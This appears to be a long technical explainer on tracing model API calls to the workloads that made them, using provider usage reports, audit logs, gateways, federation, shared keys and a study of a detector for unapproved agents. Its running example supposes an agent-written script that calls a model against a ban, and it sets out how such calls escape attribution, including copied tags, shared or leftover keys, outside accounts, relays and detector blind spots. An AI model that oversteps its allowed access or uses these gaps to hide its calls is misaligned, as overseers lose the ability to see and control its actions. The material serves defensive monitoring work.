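Anthropic's older cost report offers only daily figures, grouped by workspace or by a description of the charge. The description includes the model but not the key. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices the script costs about 23 cents a night:

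48,000 × $4/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.232.

A week of runs costs about $1.62. If other programs in the workspace use the same model, the report merges these 23 cents with their charges, and nothing in it can be traced to the script. If no other program there uses the model, a charge for Claude Opus 5.5 appears in that workspace for the first time on Tuesday. That would be a useful lead, but it wouldn't identify the program.

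On 29 October 2026 Anthropic launched a replacement, the Usage and Cost Analytics API, in beta. It can break down both tokens and cost by API key and by the user or service account behind each request. If the script had its own credential, its 23 cents would appear as a separate entry. Anthropic labels the older reports legacy but still supports them, so an investigator should check which ones the organisation's dashboards use.

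Usage and cost figures don't always cover the same activity. Charges for code execution appear in the older cost report but not in the usage report. The reverse is true of Priority Tier, one of Anthropic's service levels. The difference is larger for organisations on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for its chat and coding products. Their usage report leaves out Claude Code in the terminal, in code editors and in the desktop app, while their cost report includes its usage-based charges. If the agent that wrote the script was Claude Code on such a plan, its own work on Monday might appear in the cost report with no matching tokens in the usage report, and this mismatch would not be evidence of a second, unknown workload.

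### OpenAI's usage reports

OpenAI's *Usage* reference describes totals that a customer can group by project, user, API key and model. These totals include the number of model requests, which Anthropic's usage report omits. If the report script used OpenAI, the investigator could see whether the 50,000 tokens came from one request or from twenty. A single request for the whole run would rule out an agent loop through that credential, while twenty could come from either a loop or a script that summarises twenty tables one after another.

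OpenAI's cost figures can be grouped by project, key or line item, so they can show the cost of a dedicated key separately too. In both reports, an identity field contains a value only if the query groups by that field. A query without grouping returns one total for everyone.

An investigator can also look in the wrong report. OpenAI has ten usage reports, with separate ones for text completions, embeddings (numerical representations of text that programs use for search), images, speech, transcription and other services. If the agent's script had sent meeting recordings to a transcription model instead of figures to a text model, the usage would be recorded as seconds of audio in the transcription report, and an investigator who looked only at tokens in the completions report could miss it. Some services also offer less detail about the caller. OpenAI breaks down sessions of its code interpreter,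 which runs code for a model, only by project, so its usage data doesn't distinguish between two keys in the same project.

### How federated calls appear in the totals

The report job in the example has no API key of its own and acts through the service account daily-report. On the Claude Platform, usage totals can be filtered and grouped by service account, according to Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report*. Anthropic also says the usage counts towards the workspace in which the account acted, as it would with an API key. Tuesday's 50,000 tokens therefore appear under both daily-report and that workspace.

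If daily-report also has a static key, which administrators have been able to create since 27 August 2026, its total may include usage from any program that holds the key as well as from the federated job. Grouping by both service account and key should separate them, because usage through a static key has a key identifier. Anthropic's description of the report doesn't specify what the key field contains for a federated request, but a test request from a federated job would show it. Until then, an empty key field could mean playground use or federation.

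OpenAI's usage results have no field for a service account. The investigator has to find a federated workload by project, user or key, and OpenAI's descriptions of the user and key fields don't mention service accounts. The project is the safest choice. If each model-calling job has its own project and nobody else has credentials for it, the organisation can attribute the project's total to that job without knowing how OpenAI fills in the other two fields. In the example, a project named "daily report" would show 50,000 tokens on Tuesday, and a project shared by the whole data team would show only a slightly higher total.

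### Whether Anthropic's audit log includes model requests

Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (March 2026) says the API doesn't log model requests, but Anthropic's June federation announcement says the audit logs record every exchange and request. These statements contradict each other if they refer to the same log and "request" means a model request.

The word "request" probably covers more than one kind of record. The Compliance API's activity feed can include token exchanges and some Claude API requests that don't call a model. The March announcement lists creating and downloading files among the activities covered. When a program acts with an API key, the details recorded include the key, network address and user agent (a string naming the client software), according to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. Model requests appear as totals under the service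 account in the usage report. If so, the June announcement uses "audit logs" loosely to mean everything that Anthropic records under a service account.

Anthropic doesn't state this explicitly, and it may have extended the feed since March. An organisation can check by enabling the feed, sending one model request from a federated job and searching the feed a few minutes later. If the feed contains the exchange but not the model request, the narrower reading is correct.

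The answer affects how much an investigator can infer from an empty feed. If the narrower reading is correct, an empty feed is no evidence that nobody called a model, because a program with a static key could make thousands of requests without adding an entry. In the example, the feed would contain Tuesday's exchange and the usage report would contain the tokens, but only the service account and the time would connect them.

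The feed is more useful for finding out how a program got its credential. Anthropic lists 645 event types, including API key creation. If the agent's script had used a new key instead of federation, the feed could show which account created that key and when, as long as the feed was already on.

Anthropic warns that a log entry labelled as a user's action may come from a process that Anthropic ran on the user's behalf. The label identifies the affected account, so an investigator may need other evidence that the user took the action.

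Claude Enterprise customers can also use the Compliance API to retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions. The transcripts may help reconstruct what the coding agent did on Monday, but they wouldn't include model calls from a pipeline script, which isn't a Claude Code session.

### Amazon Bedrock

Some organisations access models through a cloud company instead of their developers. Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models from several developers and bills for them through the customer's AWS account. The customer can attribute a call in four ways, which require different amounts of preparation.

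| Method | What it identifies | What must be in place before the call |
|---|---|---|
| IAM principal | The user or role whose credentials signed the request | Nothing for the audit log; a billing option for costs |
| Application inference profile | A named profile that the code used in place of the model's own name | A tagged profile, and code that uses it |
| Request metadata | Labels that the code attached to the request | Code that adds the labels, and invocation logging |
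| Invocation log | The principal, model and token counts of one request, and optionally its text | Invocation logging |

Attributing requests to an IAM principal, meaning a user or role in the AWS permission system, needs the least preparation. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records Bedrock model requests by default, and customers can view the last 90 days of events without any setup. Each entry shows the principal, time, network address and model, but not the prompt. If the report job used Bedrock, the investigator could find Tuesday's individual request in CloudTrail, which isn't possible with Anthropic's or OpenAI's usage totals.

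A pipeline job normally takes on a role for a limited time, and the principal's identifier then consists of the role and a session name. The role is the more reliable part, because AWS has checked that the caller was allowed to use it. The session name is usually text that the caller chose, so a session named "translation" under the report job's role is still evidence that the report job made the call.

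An application inference profile lets an organisation divide its Bedrock costs by team or application. If a script calls the model directly instead of through the profile, its tokens don't count towards the profile's total. The organisation can prevent this by setting permissions to deny requests made without an approved profile, so that an agent's script would fail on its first run unless it used one.

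Request metadata gives the finest detail, since the code can label each request with a job name, a run identifier or a commit. The labels are only as accurate as the code that writes them. Customers see them in the invocation log, which AWS leaves off by default. Turning the log on after an incident doesn't recover earlier requests or their prompts, so CloudTrail is the best remaining evidence of those calls.

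### One request in a gateway's log

A gateway relays each request separately, so it can record details that a provider's totals leave out. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit, the span, describes one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend naming the span for a model call after the operation and the requested model, which gives "chat claude-opus-5-5" in the example. OpenTelemetry marks these conventions as in development, so field names may change and products may differ.

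Suppose the organisation had routed the report job through a gateway and given the job its own gateway key. The entry for Tuesday's call might look like this, with standard OpenTelemetry names where they exist.

| Field | Invented value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 02:09:13 to 02:09:41 | The gateway's clock |
| Gateway credential | The report job's key | The caller, checked by the gateway |
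| Network address | The pipeline machine's address | The connection to the gateway |
| gen_ai.operation.name | chat | The request |
| gen_ai.request.model | claude-opus-5-5 | The request |
| gen_ai.response.model | claude-opus-5-5 | The provider's reply |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | 48,000 | The provider's reply |
| gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | 2,000 | The provider's reply |
| user_agent.original | The name and version of a client library | The request |
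| Tag | job=daily-report | The request |

Unlike Anthropic's totals, this entry shows that there was one request, not several, and gives its exact time, which makes it easier to match with the pipeline's log. It may also be the only record that identifies the caller, because a gateway often uses a single provider key for all the traffic it relays. The gateway records only requests that pass through it.

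A gateway can also store the prompt and the reply. The text would show whether the script had sent the day's figures or something more sensitive. Text from several requests would show whether the program was running an agent loop. The usage reports from Anthropic and OpenAI don't contain this text, so an organisation that wants it must arrange to store it. Stored prompts can include personal data and business secrets, which is a reason to restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period.

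Since 11 August 2026, Anthropic's API responses have included a header that identifies the workspace to which the caller's key or token belongs. A gateway that saves this header can link requests to the workspace totals in Anthropic's usage report. Because Anthropic supplies the identifier, the link doesn't depend on how the script describes itself.

On 14 October 2026 Anthropic also launched a beta OpenTelemetry export that can supply records of individual requests, called spans, without a gateway. Anthropic's client libraries can emit spans from inside the calling program, or Anthropic's API can send them to a destination the customer has set up in the console. The API's spans are better evidence for an investigation because the agent-written code doesn't produce them. A script that contacted the API without Anthropic's library would emit no library spans.

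OpenTelemetry's conventions also allow for models that run in the same process as the program using them. A call to such a model never reaches a provider or gateway, so the only span is one the program emits itself.

### Checked fields and supplied fields

The last column of the gateway table matters because a log displays all its fields in the same way, whatever their origin. The server checks or measures some values itself. For example, a gateway checks that a key is valid, matches it to the person or team the organisation assigned it to, and records the time and the connecting address. Other values, such as tags and user-agent strings, are text from the calling program that the server copies into the log without verifying it.

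Supplied fields can be wrong without any intent to deceive. When the agent wrote the report script on Monday, it might have copied the model call from the approved translation job, including the tag "job=translation". An investigator who grouped Tuesday's requests by tag would attribute the 50,000 tokens to the translation job and find nothing unusual, since that job has permission to use a model. Grouping by credential would give the right answer if the two jobs have different credentials. If they share one, the misleading tag may be the only field that appears to separate them, so the investigator would have to rely on the pipeline's run times.

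A user-agent string is a slightly better lead because client libraries normally write it. If the string on Tuesday's request names Anthropic's Python library and the translation job uses Java, the request probably came from another program. A specific version number narrows the search to projects that had installed that version. But any program can replace the string, so it should only suggest where to look. Request metadata on Bedrock has the same weakness, and so does Anthropic's user profile feature, which lets a company specify which of its customers a request is for. Anthropic can record the profile, but the calling code supplies it.

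Checked fields also have limits, since someone may have copied a valid key and many jobs can share one network address. The model's name can appear in both categories, because the code specifies a model in its request and the provider reports in its reply which model it used. If the two differ, the reply is better evidence of which model ran. The request still matters for the instruction claim, since it shows what the code was written to do.

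An organisation can turn a supplied label into a checked one by having the gateway assign it. The gateway looks up the credential, finds that it belongs to the report job, and writes "daily-report" into the log regardless of what the script sent. It should keep the script's tag in a separate field. In the example, the two fields would contain "daily-report" and "translation", and the mismatch would give the investigator a reason to read the script.

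## Shared keys and pooled service accounts

A shared credential is a key or service account that several workloads use. Its records identify the group of workloads that hold it, but not which of them made a call. If the report script and the translation job share a credential, it can't be used to correct the script's misleading tag.

A usage record shows that the caller was one of the workloads that could have presented the credential. If the credential is dedicated, there is only one such workload, so the record identifies it. If the credential is shared, the record fits each of those workloads equally well. Sharing doesn't weaken the call claim, but it leaves the workload claim and the claims that follow it unresolved.

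The rules for a federated service account and the organisation's list of repositories are usually enough for an administrator to work out which programs can use the account. Any program with a copy of a static key can use it, and a register of intended users won't show copies that nobody recorded.

### Forty jobs with one key

Suppose the data team's 40 pipeline jobs, including the report job, all send model requests through the gateway with the same key. Tuesday's gateway log contains the same unexpected request as before, from 02:09:13 to 02:09:41, but under the shared key.

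The key narrows the search to 40 jobs. Six of them were running at 02:09, and only the report job and the translation job use the model in the log, Claude Opus 5.5. The log alone can't show which of the two was responsible, because the only other clue is the copied tag. Without a gateway, the investigator would have to rely on the provider's usage report, which would add together everything the 40 jobs used in that minute and might not show the 50,000 tokens as a separate figure.

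If no evidence favours either job, each has a 50 per cent probability of being the caller. With the other five claims still at 95 per cent, confidence in the whole chain falls from about 74 per cent to 39 per cent (0.5 × 0.95⁵). The 50 per cent figure is correct only if the list of 40 is complete. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the caller was another program with a copy of the key, each job's probability drops to 45 per cent.

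To eliminate the other 38 jobs, the investigator needs to check the code that each of the six jobs was running that night. If the team keeps a register of which jobs use which models, it may be out of date. The agent added the report job's model call only on Monday, so a register from last month would omit that job and wrongly leave the translation job as the only candidate.

The job that calls the model more often isn't necessarily the more likely source of an unexpected request, either. If the translation job sends 19 requests for every one from the report job, a request picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of being from the translation job. That figure doesn't apply here, because the investigator picked this request for being unexpected. A new caller also has a shorter history than an established one, so it will usually have fewer past requests even if it sent this one.

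### Details that can narrow the group

The most useful details are the ones the server supplies, because the calling code can't misstate them. The table ranks the details roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Detail | Who supplies it | What it can rule out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, compared with job schedules and runs | The server's clock | Jobs that were not running | Several jobs run at once |
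| Source address | The server, from the connection | Jobs on other machines or networks | Many jobs reach the internet through one address |
| Model that replied | The server | Jobs whose deployed code uses other models | Several jobs use the same model |
| Workspace | The calling code chooses it, and the server checks access | Jobs that have no access to that workspace | All the jobs use one workspace |
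| User agent | The calling code, usually through a library | Nothing by itself | Several jobs use the same library, or the code replaces the text |
| Request metadata | The calling code, unless a gateway writes it | Nothing by itself | Someone copied the label or left it out |

The workspace recorded for a request is only partly reliable, because some keys work in more than one workspace. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a program using such a key must name the workspace in each request, and the API refuses the request if the key's owner has no access to that workspace. The recorded workspace is therefore one the key can access, but any program with the key could have chosen it.

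A missing label is also weak evidence of where a request came from. AWS's *Best practices for cost attribution* explains that Bedrock accepts requests without metadata. If the translation job has always labelled its requests, an unlabelled one probably came from elsewhere, but a new version of the job might have dropped the label.

An organisation can make source addresses more useful by sending its production services and its pipeline jobs through different addresses, so that the address field alone separates the two groups. Anthropic also lets customers restrict the addresses from which a key works. This limits W even for a static key, since a copy of the key would not work on a machine outside the permitted range.

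### What the pipeline's run log can settle

The pipeline keeps its own log of each run, with a start and end time for every step, so these times don't depend on what either script printed. Suppose the translation job's log shows that its model step ran from 02:02 to 02:06, after which the job spent several minutes copying files. The report job's log shows a step that ran from 02:09:10 to 02:09:44. The request falls inside that step, so the report job almost certainly made it. The translation job could still have made the request if its model step started a program that kept running in the background after the step ended, so that needs to be checked.

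If both jobs were running a model step at 02:09, the investigator can compare the size of the request with each job's workload. A translation job that handled three short documents that night would not need 48,000 input tokens. For a more careful comparison, the investigator could run both deployed versions on the same inputs in an isolated environment.

Repeated calls also help identify the caller. On Tuesday, the report job started at 02:07:40 and the request followed 93 seconds later. The job's start time will vary from night to night, so if the request follows about 93 seconds after the start every night for a week, the pattern is hard to explain unless the report job is the caller. An unrelated job that runs during 30 per cent of the requests would be running during all seven only about 0.02 per cent of the time (0.3⁷) if the overlaps were independent. They aren't independent for a job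 on a similar nightly schedule, such as the translation job, which might overlap every time. The interval after the start is therefore better evidence than the overlap alone.

The team can also pause the report job for one night. If the request disappears and the other jobs run as usual, the report job very probably caused it. Pausing a job needs its owner's agreement and wouldn't suit a service that customers depend on.

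### Wildcard rules

Federation can bring back the same ambiguity if its rules are too broad. One of Anthropic's sample conditions accepts runs on the main or release branch of any repository in an organisation. OpenAI also accepts mappings such as `repository:my-org/*`, where the asterisk matches any repository name.

Suppose the organisation has 300 repositories and one such rule, which maps them all to a service account called "pipelines". A usage record for "pipelines" shows that some job in one of the 300 repositories called a model. Unlike a rule written for the report job, this shared rule isn't evidence that an administrator expected the job to use a model.

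OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, which covers access for its coding agent, describes the arrangement as many external identities mapping to one rule and one OpenAI identity. It advises against matching every repository in an organisation when a rule could instead check for a specific repository, workflow file, branch or protected environment. Several rules can map to the same identity, and OpenAI recommends a separate rule for each workload when a customer wants clearer audit attribution. Separate rules also let an administrator disable one workload without stopping the others.

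OpenAI's API is less flexible because it allows only one mapping between a given identity provider and a given service account. If ten repositories share an account through the same provider entry, one mapping has to match all ten, and the easiest way to write it is with a wildcard. Giving each repository its own service account with an exact mapping is more work but keeps their records separate.

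Usage is easier to trace with a wildcard than with a shared static key, because each identity token still belongs to a particular run. If the pipeline logged the run identifier when the job requested its token, the organisation can match the token exchange to that run even though 300 repositories share the account.

### One key behind a gateway

When a gateway uses a single provider key, the provider sees one caller, however many there are. Attribution still works if the gateway gives each caller a separate gateway key and keeps its log. If the callers also share a gateway key, as the 40 jobs do in the example, you can't tell them apart by credential in either log.

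The AWS audit log would normally show the gateway's own role for every request to Amazon Bedrock, but the gateway can pass on some of the distinction between callers. AWS describes gateways that take on a role separately for each user or customer, so that the identity in the billing records varies with the caller. It advises such gateways to reuse each set of temporary credentials until it expires, because requesting new ones for every model call can exceed AWS's limits. AWS also recommends permissions that refuse requests to Bedrock from outside the gateway's role. Without them, a script could bypass the gateway's log.

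### Keys issued for several people

Anthropic now offers personal keys, service account keys and an older kind called workspace keys. A workspace key belongs only to the workspace, so a request made with one isn't tied to a particular user or service account. Anthropic recommends replacing workspace keys and tells customers to link a key to a service account if several users will share it.

Using a service account is sensible for continuity, because the account remains when an employee leaves, but it doesn't identify which developer or script made a request. If five developers and a dozen scripts use one key that belongs to the account "data-team", the usage report shows "data-team" for all of them. Because the report shows a name, which it wouldn't for a workspace key, it can look more precise than it is.

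A shared personal key is worse because the records contain a real person's name. If the report job still uses a personal key that a developer created last year, the usage report would attribute the nightly calls to that developer, who may never have seen the script. Anthropic warns that a shared personal key acts as one person and stops working when that person leaves.

*AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes the same problem with agents that employees build inside office software. These agents often run on their creator's API key or on a connection that a team shares. The logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's, so an investigator can't easily tell the two apart.

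### Static keys left over from before federation

A workload with a correct federation rule can still use an old shared key. According to Anthropic, its client libraries use the first credential they find. They look first in the program's own code, then for a static key in an environment variable (a setting that the machine passes to the program), then in a selected configuration profile, and fourth in the federation settings. Anthropic says a leftover key therefore "silently shadows federation".

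In the example, an administrator might have set up federation for the report job under the service account daily-report without removing the team's old key from the job's settings. Tuesday's tokens would then appear under the old key, and the authentication history would show no exchange for daily-report. An investigator who took the missing exchange as proof that the report job made no call would rule out the program that made the call.

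During a normal migration, a workload can easily keep using a shared key after the team sets up federation. Anthropic tells customers to leave the old key in place while they set up federation and check which credential the workload is using, then to remove the key everywhere it is set, check again and delete it. If a team stops after the first check, its records may still show the shared key even though federation is configured. Deleting the key reveals the mistake, because any job that still depends on it fails.

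OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the opposite order. OpenAI says Codex uses federation ahead of API keys and stored logins if either of its federation settings is present. A leftover key may therefore have a different effect in each company's products, so an organisation that uses both should test which credential each program presents.

### How common sharing is

Surveys from 2026 suggest that sharing is common, but their figures range from 3 to 43 per cent. The largest survey is by Postman, which makes API tools. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about a third of the companies Postman surveyed give every agent its own identity. *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, a Japanese article by ITmedia on the same survey, gives more exact figures for sharing.

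The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) presents a survey that Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for and helped write. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates carried out for Cequence, an API security company. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* presents the identity company's own survey of security chiefs.

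| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Postman, in ITmedia | 8,953 developers, architects and executives worldwide | 30.1% let agents share the credentials of ordinary API clients |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 228 IT and security professionals, online, in January 2026 | 43% use shared service accounts for agents |
| Okta | Chief information security officers | 21% use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions for agents |
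| Enterprise Management Associates, in SecureWorld | 202 IT and security leaders at large organisations | 3% say agents share or inherit credentials; 32.2% require unique identities but don't enforce this consistently |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the spread. If the Cloud Security Alliance's 228 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on its 43 per cent would be only about 6 percentage points. The wording of the questions probably explains more of it. The alliance's respondents could choose several answers, since 43 per cent reported shared accounts, 52 per cent reported workload identities and 31 per cent reported agents that act under a person's identity. The 43 per cent therefore includes organisations that share accounts for only some of their agents. Okta's figure may include accounts that have broad permissions but only one user.

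The 3 per cent figure almost certainly underestimates sharing, because the 32.2 per cent would include organisations that enforce a rule only sometimes, and some of their agents may well share credentials. Together the two groups make up about 35 per cent, which is closer to Postman's result. The respondents also seem to have been optimistic about their own controls. SecureWorld reports that 94 per cent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7 per cent said they limited each agent's access to its task.

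The four companies behind these surveys all sell products that address the problem, and the surveys rely on what people say about their own organisations. Markovic's article draws on what Nudge Security, a security company, observed in its customers' systems. This avoids the weaknesses of self-reporting, but the customers may not be typical. Markovic also says only that agents "often" use a creator's credential or a shared connection.

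These figures are also only indirect evidence about deferred calls, because they concern agents' credentials, not those of the code agents write. A company could give its coding agent a separate identity and still run 40 pipeline jobs on one key. Postman's figure of 30.1 per cent is the most direct, since it describes agents and ordinary programs that share credentials. The same survey found that 22.1 per cent of organisations leave credentials in environment variables or settings files, according to ITmedia. Anthropic's libraries check environment variables for a static key before trying federation, so the leftover-key problem could be widespread.

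Old projects can add forgotten members to W. SecureWorld reports that organisations had paused, discontinued or abandoned 30 per cent of their agent pilots, and that most of these still had working credentials.

### Why teams share keys

Teams share keys partly because one key means only one secret to create, store and replace. With Anthropic's optional 30-day expiry for new keys, 40 separate keys would need about 490 replacements a year, compared with about 12 for a single key. Nobody can extend a key's expiry date or reactivate an expired key, so each missed replacement stops a job.

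In a SANS Institute survey of more than 500 security professionals, 76 per cent of organisations reported growth in service accounts, API keys and other non-human identities (Infosecurity Magazine, *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*). A small platform team may reasonably hesitate to add 40 more credentials.

But a shared key is simpler to replace only in theory, because all 40 jobs have to switch before anyone can delete the old key, and any job the team forgets will fail. If one job leaks the key, the team also has to update all 40 urgently. With separate keys, the team could disable the leaked one and leave the other 39 jobs running.

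Quotas are a weaker reason to share a key than they first appear. According to Anthropic, federated tokens on the Claude Platform follow the workspace's rate limits, as API keys do, so splitting a key within a workspace doesn't by itself divide the team's allowance into 40 small ones. With separate workspaces, however, a busy job in one can't necessarily use capacity left over by an idle job in another.

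Reporting across many keys can also be tedious. In *Feature Request*, on OpenAI's community forum, MelvinO explains that OpenAI's usage and cost reports group spending by a key's identifier, not its name, so MelvinO's team has to match many identifiers to products by hand. Another forum member suggests a separate project for each product, since projects have readable names. An organisation that prefers separate keys can keep its own dated list of identifiers and workloads. That list is worth having anyway, because an investigator will need to know who held each key on a particular night.

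A team can also share keys among small groups of jobs, for example by dividing the 40 jobs at random into eight groups of five and giving each group its own key. In the example, only one other job matched the time and model of Tuesday's request. The chance that it shares the report job's key is 4 in 39, or about 10 per cent. Eight keys would therefore have had about a 90 per cent chance of distinguishing the two jobs, and would need only a fifth as many replacements as 40 keys.

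It is better for jobs that share a key to run at different hours or use different models. Grouping jobs by team or purpose may be worse than grouping them at random, because related jobs tend to run at similar times and use the same model. The best candidates for dedicated credentials are jobs whose code is written by agents under a spawn ban, since an investigation is most likely to concern those jobs.

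### What separate credentials restore

An organisation can separate its callers without giving each job a static provider key.

| Change | What it restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway key for each caller | The caller of each request, in the gateway's log | A server to run and protect, a block on direct access, and logs that the organisation must keep itself |
| Federation with a narrow rule and a service account for each workload | The workload behind each exchange, and its usage total where the provider reports by service account | An administrator's time, provider limits on the number of rules, and a search for leftover keys |
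| A separate project or workspace for each workload | The workload's total usage and cost | More projects to administer, separate limits, and no way to tell apart programs within a project |

Gateway keys give the most detailed record because the gateway logs every request. But someone can still copy a key, and the provider's own totals remain pooled. If the organisation deletes the gateway's log after 30 days, only those pooled totals are left.

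Some products combine a gateway with a form of identity that is harder to copy. Help Net Security's *Postman Passport controls API access without exposing credentials* (2026) describes a proxy that keeps the real API key inside the customer's own systems. Each developer or agent receives a reference that works only through the proxy and only for the identity that requested it. Postman says this lets security teams attribute every call. The article is a product announcement and doesn't test that claim, but the design addresses both the copying and the pooling of shared keys.

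Federation is the better choice where an investigator may have to prove which workload made a call, because there is no lasting key for another program to hold. Separate projects are the simplest to understand and work well for a few important services, but they become hard to manage with hundreds of small jobs. An organisation whose gateway supports federation can also use it to authenticate callers to the gateway, which gives it a log entry for each request and a caller identity it can trust.

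### Splitting a key after an incident

Separate credentials help only with calls made after the change. If the data team gives each of its 40 jobs a separate key on Wednesday, Tuesday's log entries still contain the old shared key. AWS's billing labels have the same limitation. According to AWS, they appear in cost reports only after the customer activates them, and activation doesn't apply to earlier costs.

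Splitting a shared key can remove evidence, because once an administrator replaces the old key in a job's settings, they no longer show that the job held it. Before making the change, the team should save the list of jobs that had the key, the access history for where it was stored, and the pipeline logs for the period in question. The old key's name is easier to recover because Anthropic keeps deleted keys in the customer's list with the status "archived". An investigator can still match an identifier in an old report to the right key.

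Splitting a shared key can still help identify which workload made earlier calls. Suppose the same request appears early on Thursday under the report job's new key, for the same model, with about 50,000 tokens, 93 seconds after the job starts. The investigator then knows that the report job made Thursday's call. If the job's code hasn't changed since Monday, it very probably made Tuesday's call too. This inference is weaker if someone edited the script while changing its key.

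Watching the old key after the split is also useful. If all 40 jobs have moved to new keys and requests continue under the old one, some program outside the list has a copy. This check requires leaving the old key active for a while. If the key may have leaked, the team should instead disable it at once, even though it may then never find the unlisted program.

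## Model calls made outside the organisation's accounts

The keys, service accounts and gateways described so far all belong to the organisation. If the agent's script uses somebody else's account, or a model that runs on the pipeline machine, the organisation's usage records won't include the call. An empty usage report for Tuesday therefore shows only that no call went through the accounts the report covers.

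### Who holds the missing record

| Route to the model | Who has the usage record | What the organisation may still observe |
|---|---|---|
| A personal account with a familiar provider | The provider, which shows it to the account's owner | A connection to the provider with no matching tokens in the organisation's own report |
| A reseller | The reseller, which shows it to its customer | A connection to the reseller, or a setting that redirects requests there |
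| A model running locally | Nobody, unless the program keeps a log | A process that loads a model, or the download of the model's files |

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes two kinds of reseller. Aggregators offer many developers' models through one API, while relays resell a provider's API under a different domain name. Most agents and client libraries can switch between routes through a single environment variable that holds the API's address. The code may not change, so an investigator should search both the repository and the pipeline's settings for such variables.

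An agent's script might use an outside account by accident rather than to hide the call, for example by picking up a personal key that a developer left in the job's settings.

### A detector for unapproved agents

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for unapproved agents on employees' Windows laptops. Every hour, it scans the machine's running processes, open connections, installed software and configuration, but not the content of any conversation. If it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

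The program relies on a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for online services. Each entry is a host name, domain ending or address range. The entries include 50 for model providers, 29 for platforms that host openly available models, 25 for aggregators and 7 for relays. Such a list goes out of date quickly. An earlier version lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic publishes for its API.

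A catalogue would be unnecessary if agents behaved distinctively enough. An agent typically holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, so a rule could look for that pattern. Canale and Soulis argue that such a rule cannot work alone. They describe a running program p by a pair,

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)),

where β(p) is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι(p) is the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). For example, a could be an agent that contacts a model API, and b the same script pointed at an index of software packages. Any detector f that uses only β must give f(a) = f(b), so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin.

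The logic is sound, but its importance in practice depends on how much β includes. Many model APIs send their answers a few words at a time, unlike a package index. A detector that measured this could tell the two programs apart. Canale and Soulis accept that richer behavioural features might work, but they tested only simpler rules.

### The test bench and its results

The bench consisted of 12 synthetic agents, 3 non-agent AI programs, and 9 ordinary workloads. Most of the agents kept a connection open to a real model API, polled it every five seconds with an invalid key, and sent harmless commands to a shell. Three of the ordinary workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the same scripts against services without AI. Others did common development tasks, such as installing a package. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times with ordinary user rights and five times as administrator.

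The evaluation compared Agent Detector with three simpler rules. The signature rule looked for the names of known programs. The interpreter rule flagged any language runtime, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The any-process rule applied the same test to every program. In the table, a case counts as detected if the rule flagged it in most of the five runs with ordinary user rights.

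| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Other AI software found, of 3 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. On the workstation, the any-process rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins because it checked which service each program contacted.

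The report script in the running example resembles one of the three other AI programs, a Python script that calls Anthropic's API and has no tools. Neither behavioural rule flagged the Python script, because it never started a shell. Agent Detector found it in every run because Anthropic publishes a dedicated address range. If the script had used a provider without one, the connection alone would have produced only a low-confidence finding, below the level that triggers a notice. A detector designed for agents may therefore miss a simple deferred call, even though a ban on models covers it.

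The detector's main limitation was that it could identify the provider behind a connection for only a few minutes. Many providers use a content delivery network, which serves unrelated companies from the same addresses. To tell which company a program had contacted, Agent Detector looked up the address in the DNS cache, where Windows temporarily stores the names it has looked up and their addresses. These entries lasted at most one to five minutes, depending on the provider. In a separate test, 12 agents kept their connections open for six minutes, but the detector could not attribute any of the connections after 295 seconds. It could never attribute one connection to OpenAI.

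Another test used an agent that called Anthropic every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds after each call. Fifteen of 40 scans at random intervals detected it (38 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 23 to 54). Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, one that used a relay not listed in the catalogue, and one inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop.

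### From one workstation to pipeline runners

A bench this small can show, with a single clear example, that a method fails in a particular situation, but not how often it would fail across a company. Even if the nine ordinary workloads were a random sample, zero false alarms among them would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 28 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/9)). The workloads weren't a random sample. Canale and Soulis also corrected their program twice after seeing its mistakes on the bench, so five of the cases confirm that the corrections work but don't test the program on anything new.

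The study didn't include Linux, which many runners (the machines that carry out pipeline jobs) use. Canale and Soulis expect the approach to carry over because Linux also has lists of processes and connections, though it keeps a weaker history of what has run. The argument about twins certainly carries over because it doesn't depend on the operating system. A typical pipeline job uses an interpreter, downloads packages over encrypted connections and starts shells, so twins are probably even more common on runners, and the behavioural rules would flag much of the pipeline's normal work.

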